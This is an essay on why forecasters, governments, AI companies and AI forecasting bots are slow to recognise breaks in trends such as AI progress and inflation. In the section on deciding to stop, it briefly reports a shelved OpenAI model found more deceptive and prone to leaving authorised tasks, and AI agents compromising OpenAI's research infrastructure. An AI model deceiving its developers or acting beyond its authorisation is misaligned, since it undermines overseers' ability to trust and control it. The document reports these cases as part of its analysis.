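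Lawmakers' positions nevertheless changed quickly. A June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By July they had a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In December, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and two newer bills all left stronger state laws in place.

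*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and might limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

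If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, those measures would begin around September 2028. Over those 18 months, at the doubling times METR published in January 2026, AI's time horizon would grow about sevenfold on the slowest trend and about 70-fold on the fastest. Some of the delay may be unavoidable, because a new regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards. But a rule based on what models could do when the law passed would be badly out of date when it took effect.

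### Why officials are in a different position from forecasters

A forecaster tries to state the right probability, while an official also has to consider how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a new model might enable a cyberattack that would cost $50 billion, and holding the model back for a month would prevent the attack but cost $1 billion. Holding it back is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 2%. An official who thinks the chance is 5% should hold it back, even though a forecaster who agrees would call the attack very unlikely.

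Governments often have reason to be cautious when they budget for growth from AI. If they spend the proceeds of an AI boom in advance and the boom never comes, they may have to borrow heavily. Underestimating growth is usually easier to deal with, because it leaves them with more tax revenue than they expected.

The CBO's rules also keep unlikely outcomes out of its main forecast, which aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. If there is a 14% chance that AI raises growth to 5% a year and an 86% chance that growth is 1.8%, the average is about 2.2% but the median is 1.8%. A forecaster who takes rapid AI progress seriously could therefore publish the same number as one who dismisses it.

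In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) work through several long-term scenarios rather than depending on one number. The scenarios combine faster productivity growth with job losses, greater inequality or a larger share of income going to owners of capital. Governments can prepare for scenarios like these without changing their central forecast.

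Legal limits add a delay that forecasters don't face. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models that anyone can download. The government can act faster through existing executive powers, but Heath (2026) objects in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relies on broad discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A president can also withdraw an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's.

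Governments depend on AI companies for much of their evidence. The CRS warns that a voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that the public and lawmakers lacked meaningful insight into what the most advanced models could do. These groups were campaigning for binding rules, so they had a reason to stress the problem.

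The September accord may help, since it requires each company to hire an outside safety auditor by December 31. Further deadlines follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But the companies choose their own auditors. The accord also contains no penalties for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

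Officials rarely make forecasts about AI that anyone can score. Nobody can fully check the CBO's assumption about AI before 2036, and even then economists will have to estimate how much of the growth came from AI. The National Security Agency's tests of models are classified, so outsiders can't compare its predictions with what the models later did.

### Slow belief or deliberate waiting?

An official who hasn't acted may not believe the evidence, or may believe it and think waiting is better. The best way to tell would be to ask officials regularly for probabilities and record their answers with dates, anonymously if necessary. If their probabilities rose long before policy changed, they were slow to decide what to do. If both changed together, well after the evidence had become strong, they had probably been slow to believe it.

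A government that is waiting deliberately should also be able to say what it is waiting for. The CBO could announce that it will double its AI allowance if productivity growth exceeds a certain rate for three years. If growth did exceed that rate for three years and the CBO asked for more evidence, deliberate waiting would be a much less convincing explanation for the delay.

Inexpensive preparations are also evidence of what officials believe. An official who takes a risk seriously but doesn't want to regulate yet has good reason to hire evaluators, rehearse an emergency or draft powers for later use. The June order set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, although the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. That omission is weak evidence of the Treasury's beliefs, since agencies normally prepare their budget requests many months ahead.

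Private records may eventually settle some cases, as the transcripts of the Federal Reserve's 1996 meetings did for Greenspan. The Fed publishes its transcripts after about five years, so what its policymakers said about AI in 2026 should become public around early 2032.

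## How AI companies have judged their own technology

AI companies use their new models before anyone else can, so they could notice a break earlier than the officials who depend on the companies for evidence. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

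The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that people who see only released models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Scores for the unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. Mowshowitz also notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 in September, several weeks before METR estimated the speed-up at nearly 2.

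But insiders also have reasons to misjudge AI. A company gains from persuading investors that its models are powerful and regulators that they are safe. Finding a serious danger can delay a product that rivals are about to match. Employees mostly do programming and machine-learning research, where AI has improved fastest, and may wrongly expect other work to change as quickly. Many of them joined because they already expected rapid progress, so they may all make the same mistake.

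### Leaders' forecasts and what happened

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months and that after 12 months it might be writing "essentially all of the code" (Daring Fireball, *Claim Chowder*, 2026).

Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported that the forecast had not come true across the industry. A month after that, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* cast doubt on whether it had come true even at Anthropic. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). If he was right, the forecast came true inside Anthropic one to four months late.

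That was still an impressive forecast about Anthropic itself. According to The Decoder, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before Claude Code came out in February 2025, so nobody could have arrived at a forecast of 90% by extending that record.

However, AI could write nearly 90% of the code without replacing any of the engineers' work. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had kept writing as much by hand as before and AI had added the rest, AI's share would have been 87.5%. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

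Other forecasts are harder to score. Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" | None | Cannot be scored, because it gives only an earliest date |
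| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies" | December 2025 | Agents arrived, with little sign of a large effect on output by the deadline |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed across the industry, slightly late at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write "essentially all" code | March 2026 | Roughly true at Anthropic by its own account, unproven elsewhere |
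| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |
| Altman, October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI has an intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most software engineering in six to twelve months | January 2027 | Open |

By late 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that had defeated the best human mathematicians, which makes Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI look far more reasonable than it did in 2025. But powerful AI also has to work across most fields, and in April 2026 AI was still failing more than 95% of remote freelance projects, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026). The same source cites a later date from Amodei, who said AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027.

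Altman's forecast about agents was too early even for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher made modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. Agents' total running time did not exceed researchers' working time until mid-2026.

#### The research intern

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It defined such an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

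Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. Much of the published evidence also concerns how much researchers use agents. In mid-August they used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI measured running time, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this more than three days of research output.

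The figures on completed tasks are more informative. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with the definition, since interns need supervision. The next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be a harder test because it implies much less supervision.

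#### Right in direction, somewhat early?

People often say that AI company leaders correctly predict how AI will develop but expect it to happen a little too soon. The forecast about code fits that description, at least inside Anthropic, and so does Todd's ranking of forecasters, in which company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

However, seven statements from two companies are little evidence for a general rule. Getting the direction right was easy, because hardly anyone in 2025 expected AI to write less code. Words such as "may" and "plausible" also make a forecast hard to prove wrong, since they can mean a 30% chance or an 80% chance. And leaders can direct a company's work towards making its own forecasts come true. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026) reports that Altman called the research goals the "core thrust of our research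 program", so meeting one is as much evidence of OpenAI's management as of its foresight.

### Can users tell how much AI helps them?

Programmers' estimates of how much time AI saves them are one test of whether daily use makes people good judges of it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran this test at METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025.

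| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, some from leading AI companies | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. Their original estimate was 43 percentage points from the measured result, and experience closed only 4 of those points, or 9%. They had no direct way to notice the error, because nobody did the same task twice.

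The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for other kinds of work or later models. These developers were working on large, demanding projects that they knew extremely well, which left AI less room to help.

METR began a larger study in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. For those 10, AI now reduced completion time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with a confidence interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

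These numbers probably understate the benefit. METR (2026) found that some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the improvement.

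If the estimate for the original developers is roughly right, their belief that AI saved them 20% of their time was badly wrong in spring 2025 but nearly correct within a year. The 19% slowdown was a sound finding when METR published it, but the models it described were soon out of date, so people who kept citing it could have underestimated how much AI helped.

#### Speed, value and research progress

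People also mean different things when they say AI makes them faster. A researcher may use it to make a chart in an hour that would have taken two days by hand, but that nobody would have made without AI. In early 2026, METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating. Their median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value, compared with about 3 times for speed, according to Clawdbytes (2026). METR's own employees gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew how much people had overestimated the benefit before.

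Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, they said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. Better AI comes from better methods and from larger training runs. If training runs grow at their usual pace, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' effort and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

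speed of finding methods = √(effort × computing for experiments)

so researchers would need a four- to ninefold boost. Because new ideas also become harder to find, Cotra thinks the boost may now have to be about tenfold, while stressing that this is very uncertain.

Cotra's calculation shows that the staff's answer could be right, but an emoji vote on Slack is poor evidence that it is. The developers in 2025 misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower.

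METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measures AI's effect from people's work instead of asking them about it. It randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight working hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the experiment covered only one task, and its result is easy to measure.

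### Deciding whether a model is dangerous

The leading AI companies have safety policies that define danger levels in advance and call for stronger precautions once a model reaches one. To decide whether a model has reached a level, a company has to forecast what people could do with it outside the company's tests.

Tests become less useful as models improve. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research mainly by surveying 16 employees, because its models had become too capable for the tests (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's size and framing, and pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

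#### Almost twice as fast

Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold for that kind of acceleration. In Cotra's summary, Anthropic crosses it when overall progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

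A yes-or-no threshold hides this kind of uncertainty. If a company's estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, the true value has about a 46% chance of being above 2. "Not yet" is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but a reader will probably take it as much firmer than that.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra concluded that it already had.

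Cotra's conclusion depends on treating faster progress on well-specified tasks as faster progress overall. METR's team was not unanimous, and said a true rate of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Anthropic's caution is therefore defensible, but a company that waits until it is certain it has crossed a threshold like this will usually recognise it late.

#### Biology

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known weapons, and in September 2026 the company was already treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it. The higher one concerns new kinds of weapons, and in November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it.

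In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a step change in advance. If successive models solve 20%, 35% and 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, evaluators can see the threshold coming and prepare. If one model solves 20% and the next solves 90%, evaluators get their first warning only after a model has crossed the threshold. Testing could still stop that model's public release, but employees might already have been using it for weeks.

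As well as relying on the threshold, Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing, though. In August Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch dangerous requests. It then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known weapons, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes. Knowing exactly what its model could do would not have corrected the company's error about its own safeguards.

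### Deciding to stop

OpenAI has changed its release plans because of test results. On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

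The decision probably cost OpenAI sales in a competitive market, so it counts against the view that companies always find a reason to release. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the delay was short. Outsiders also can't tell how far the shelved model fell below the standard, or whether its successor met it comfortably.

A less visible decision shows how hard it is to slow a company down. In July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On August 7, it tightened restrictions because of preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59%, but researchers moved most of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total computing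 in that work fell by only about 2%.

In July, OpenAI reacted only after agents had done damage, but in August it reacted quickly, before it was sure about the danger. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn notes that this is in tension with Pachocki's argument that the need to build defences is the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly.

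#### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing if its precautions fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 the company dropped that unilateral commitment. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It also said its danger levels were more ambiguous than it had expected, because it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed one.

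Critics thought Anthropic was loosening its rules just as the rules began to matter. On November 18 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February change and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The argument about competitors is strongest if rivals would not slow down in response to a pause by Anthropic. The critics' case is stronger if a public pause by a leading company would have persuaded governments to act, but nobody has tested either possibility.

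The change affects the speed of recognition in two opposing ways. When crossing a threshold forces a costly pause, employees have a strong reason to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it, so a softer rule may make honest judgements easier. But without a fixed rule, the company has to debate what to do each time it judges that a model has crossed a threshold, under commercial pressure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore thresholds that their models cross without apparent harm, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't.

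### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic let METR study benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of how training was going, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is plausible, since describing what speeds up research could help a less careful rival. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

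Companies seldom publish their internal forecasts, so outsiders mostly score interviews, essays and announcements. Leaders make those statements partly to attract customers, investors and staff, and their private forecasts could be better or worse than their public ones. Anthropic's August report expressed less certainty in private than in public, but one document isn't enough to tell whether that is typical.

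Even OpenAI's unusually detailed September report, which shows how much its researchers used agents and how often the agents succeeded, doesn't show what the company had expected those numbers to be. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI anticipated the change or was as surprised as everyone else.

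## What shortens the lag

A forecaster with a high gain, who gives more weight to the latest surprise, adjusts faster after a break but also reacts more to noise. The table follows two invented forecasters who start with a forecast of 2 and use gains of 0.2 and 0.8. Both forecast two series with the same noise. The true average stays at 2 in the stable series and jumps to 6 in year 3 in the other.

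| Year | Stable series | Gain 0.2 | Gain 0.8 | Series with a break | Gain 0.2 | Gain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 7 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 7 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Average miss | | 1.1 | 1.4 | | 2.4 | 2.1 |

With these numbers, the high gain is better only if a break like this one happens in at least 46% of six-year periods. The threshold would be lower if the periods were a few years longer, because the low-gain forecaster is still well behind at the end of year 6.

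### Statistical remedies

A shorter estimation window works much like a higher gain. A forecaster who averages the last 40 quarters needs ten years to drop all the data from before a break, while one who averages the last eight needs two years. But the eight-quarter average has a standard error 2.2 times as large.

Old data can be worth keeping even when the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened. Suppose the average moved by 1 point four quarters ago, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. An estimate from only the four quarters since the break has a typical error of 1.0 points. Adding the last four quarters of the old regime introduces a bias of half a point but averages out more noise, so the typical error falls to 0.87. If the average had moved by 3 points, adding the old quarters would raise the typical error to 1.66.

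A forecaster can also keep the old model and add its latest error to the next forecast. Michael Clements and David Hendry developed this method, called intercept correction. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović 2026) explains that they did so because forecasts typically fail after a break when a variable's average level has shifted. If the level has shifted by d and the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error is d² + σ² without the correction. With it, the bias disappears after one period, but the forecast also includes the last outcome's noise, so the expected squared error is 2σ². The correction therefore helps only if the shift is larger than the typical noise, and in practice it often isn't. When Croushore corrected SPF inflation forecasts by their average error over the previous five years, the typical error rose.

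Forecasting changes instead of levels has a similar effect. The forecaster predicts how much the variable will change and adds that to the latest figure, so an outdated estimate of the variable's average no longer affects the forecast. If the expected change is zero, this gives the same forecast as a full intercept correction.

Neither method fixes an outdated growth rate. The solar modellers started from the latest level but expected growth to stop. They could instead have assumed that the latest growth would repeat. Doing so triples the variance of the error from noise, from 2σ² to 6σ², which would have mattered little for solar installations but would make productivity forecasts almost useless.

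#### Changing the weights on different forecasters

Organisations that use several forecasters can give more weight to the accurate ones, but a break may change who is accurate. Suppose two forecasters make unrelated errors with variances of 1 and 4. The best weights are 80% and 20%, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for a simple average. If a break swaps the forecasters' variances, the old weights give a variance of 2.6, while the simple average still gives 1.25. New weights would bring it back to 0.8, but the organisation would have to estimate them from the few errors observed since the break.

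In *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, Lee and Seregina (2023) let the weights on forecasters change after a break without discarding the older data. They separate the errors that forecasters share from those specific to each one, and estimate how the individual errors are related in each regime. A penalty keeps these relationships similar across regimes unless the data clearly show a change.

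Lee and Seregina tested the method on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, using forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment in the euro area from 1999 to early 2023. The combined forecasts were more accurate than a simple average. But the survey has many gaps, and for growth they kept 59 of the 119 forecasters and filled in their missing answers with an algorithm. The gain might therefore be smaller for a central bank using the answers as they arrive. In the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, weighting models by past accuracy had not improved case forecasts.

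Reweighting forecasts cannot correct an error that all forecasters share. If they are all 2 points too low, every weighted average of their forecasts is also 2 points too low. In Lee and Seregina's data, European forecasters tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic about growth at the same time.

### Choosing the right precedent

Most of these remedies need data from after the break, and forecasters in December 2020 had none from the coming inflation surge. Stevanović ran several methods on the data available that month and compared their forecasts for 2021. Inflation that year, measured as the average of annualised monthly changes in consumer prices, was 6.93%.

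| Method | Average forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|
| Simple model using all inflation data since 1960 | 3.52% |
| Model that switches between a low- and a high-inflation regime | 3.29% |
| Average of five machine-learning models | 3.00% |
| Model whose parameters adapt to recent data | 1.73% |
| Simple model plus its average errors from 1973–80 | 5.00% |
| Simple model using only data from 1973–80 | 6.19% |
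| Simple model plus its errors from 1978–79 | 6.83% |
| Simple model giving more weight to months with similar oil price changes | 7.82% |

The choice of historical precedent mattered more than how sophisticated the model was. The machine-learning models used about 128 economic series but did worse than a simple model that used only past inflation. The adaptive model did worst because it learned from the brief fall in prices in 2020 and adjusted in the wrong direction. Even when Stevanović let the adaptive model learn from each new month of 2021, its forecasts for the following month averaged only 4.88%.

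The 6.83% forecast looks more accurate than it was because large monthly errors cancelled out. It was almost 5 points too high for August and almost 7 points too low for October. Its average monthly miss was 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the simple model. The model that used only data from 1973–80 forecast the annual average less accurately but missed by 2.1 points in a typical month.

The 1970s are also easier to choose after the fact. Stevanović used them in May 2021 to produce unusually high forecasts, but inflation had already started to rise by then. The paper argues that the warning signs were visible in December 2020, including rising oil prices, loose monetary policy and the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure. But the New York Fed didn't launch that index until 2022, so forecasters would have had to piece together the same information from shipping costs and business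 surveys.

Letting an algorithm pick the precedent is not reliable either. The model based on periods with similar oil price changes forecast core inflation of 2.2% for 2021, but the outcome was 5.3%. The model based only on 1973–80 was almost exactly right.

Forecasters who rely on the wrong precedent can do as badly as those who use none. Suppose inflation will be 7% if the 1970s repeat themselves and 2% if they don't. A forecast of 6.2% will miss by 0.8 points if they do and 4.2 if they don't, while a forecast of 3.5% will miss by 3.5 or 1.5. The higher forecast has the smaller expected miss only if a repeat is more likely than not.

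#### Language models with different pasts

People who remember a similar regime may recognise the new one sooner. In February 2021, Americans over 60 expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, while those under 40 expected 3.0%. Older people had also expected somewhat more inflation before the pandemic, so part of the difference was an existing bias that happened to be right.

Stevanović used Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o to test how experience affects forecasts. The models received the same economic data and instructions, but some prompts told them to forecast as an economist who had worked since the early 1970s, and others as one who had started in the mid-2000s. With data from January 2021, the "experienced" economist forecast inflation of 3.87% for the year and the "young" one 2.42%. The gap was 1.70 percentage points in April and 0.38 in October.

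The experiment provides little evidence that the young economist was catching up, although Stevanović interprets the shrinking gap that way. The October forecasts for the year include nine months that had already passed, on which both economists agreed. For the remaining three months, the experienced economist forecast about 5.5% on average and the young one 4.0%. That gap of 1.5 points is as large as the one in January.

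Both models' training data also covered the 2021 surge. Stevanović argues that this should raise both economists' forecasts equally and so not change the gap. However, a prompt that mentions the 1970s might lead a model to draw on articles that compare the 1970s with 2021. Still, the experiment shows that the same model, with the same data, can give quite different forecasts depending on which past the prompt describes. A forecaster could use this deliberately by asking for a forecast based on each plausible precedent.

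### What institutions can change

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. He found that the Bank had done about as badly as other central banks during the inflation surge, but that its software was outdated and its main model had serious weaknesses. One of his 12 recommendations deals directly with slow adjustment by asking staff to point out large forecast errors and regularly discuss with policymakers whether the economy's structure has changed enough to require new assumptions.

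Bernanke also recommended that the Bank drop its fan charts, which show a range of outcomes around one central forecast, and publish alternative scenarios. The Bank promised to act on all 12 recommendations. In autumn 2024 it described three ways high inflation might fade or persist, and in May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its forecast. There is no good evidence yet that these changes help the Bank recognise a break sooner, and there may be no such evidence until the next break.

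Scenarios can help because policymakers work out their response to a new regime before they believe in it. But scenarios can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for an error, as the IEA's defence of its solar projections shows. Publishing a probability for each scenario would reduce that problem, since outsiders could see how quickly forecasters revised the probabilities.

Regular reviews of past errors don't guarantee fast adjustment. The OBR reviews its forecasts every year, yet it took seven years to make its large cut to the productivity forecast. A review needs a rule for when repeated errors should lead to a change in the forecast.

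For example, a central bank could agree to reconsider its model whenever several quarterly errors in a row have the same sign and are larger than one standard deviation. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the number of errors it waits for has these effects:

| Errors in a row | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a shift of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
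| Two | 23 quarters | 2.6 quarters |
| Three | 148 quarters | 4.3 quarters |

Waiting for a third error adds less than two quarters of delay and makes false alarms much rarer. Year-ahead forecasts would produce more false alarms because their errors overlap. A small shift would also take much longer to trigger the rule.

Agreeing on the rule in advance makes it harder to explain away each error as it comes. But an institution can still abandon the rule, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

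### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on many questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament. Equally good teams would very often differ by at least that much by chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in summer 2026, down from nine in the spring.

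The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

Some of the AI systems may also be copying other forecasters. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows participants the market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that copies the price will adjust after a break as fast as the market's traders do. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that even the market questions include few of the novel situations that decision-makers ask about. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the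 answer, but its objection matters here because a structural break is a novel situation.

#### Do they adjust faster?

AI systems should pick up news faster than human forecasters. In Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues' *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), the best single AI agent researched and answered a question for about 55 cents, so an organisation could afford to repeat an important forecast every day. An AI system also has no career reason to stick to its earlier forecasts.

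However, an AI forecaster learned from text written mostly before the break, and its instructions may make it even more cautious. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for most questions but bad just after a break. None of the bots with this prompt reached the top ten in spring 2026, so the best systems may behave differently.

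Liptay and colleagues, who build AI forecasters at the company FutureSearch, found direct signs of the problem. They asked expert forecasters to examine 130 of the worst answers by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, and the experts found serious reasoning errors in 24. In some, the agent relied on how often something had happened in the past even though the process behind it had been disrupted. In others, it reached an excellent forecast and then replaced it with a more conservative one. The agent gave more than 1,400 answers in total and the experts examined only some of the worst, so such errors may be rare overall. The researchers don't report how many of the 24 were of each kind.

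AI forecasters have been too slow to update on AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September. One miss could be bad luck, but Alexander says both groups have underestimated AI progress every year.

None of this measures how long an AI forecaster takes to recover from a break. Tournament scores average over many questions, most of which don't involve a break. Testing the systems on old breaks is difficult because their training data covers what happened. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, seemed to use later information when it answered questions from October 2025.

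A fair test would ask people and AI systems the same questions every week, starting before a break that neither could have read about, and compare how long their errors take to halve afterward. Researchers can't schedule a break, so they would have to keep asking through years without one, which would also show how often each group raises false alarms.
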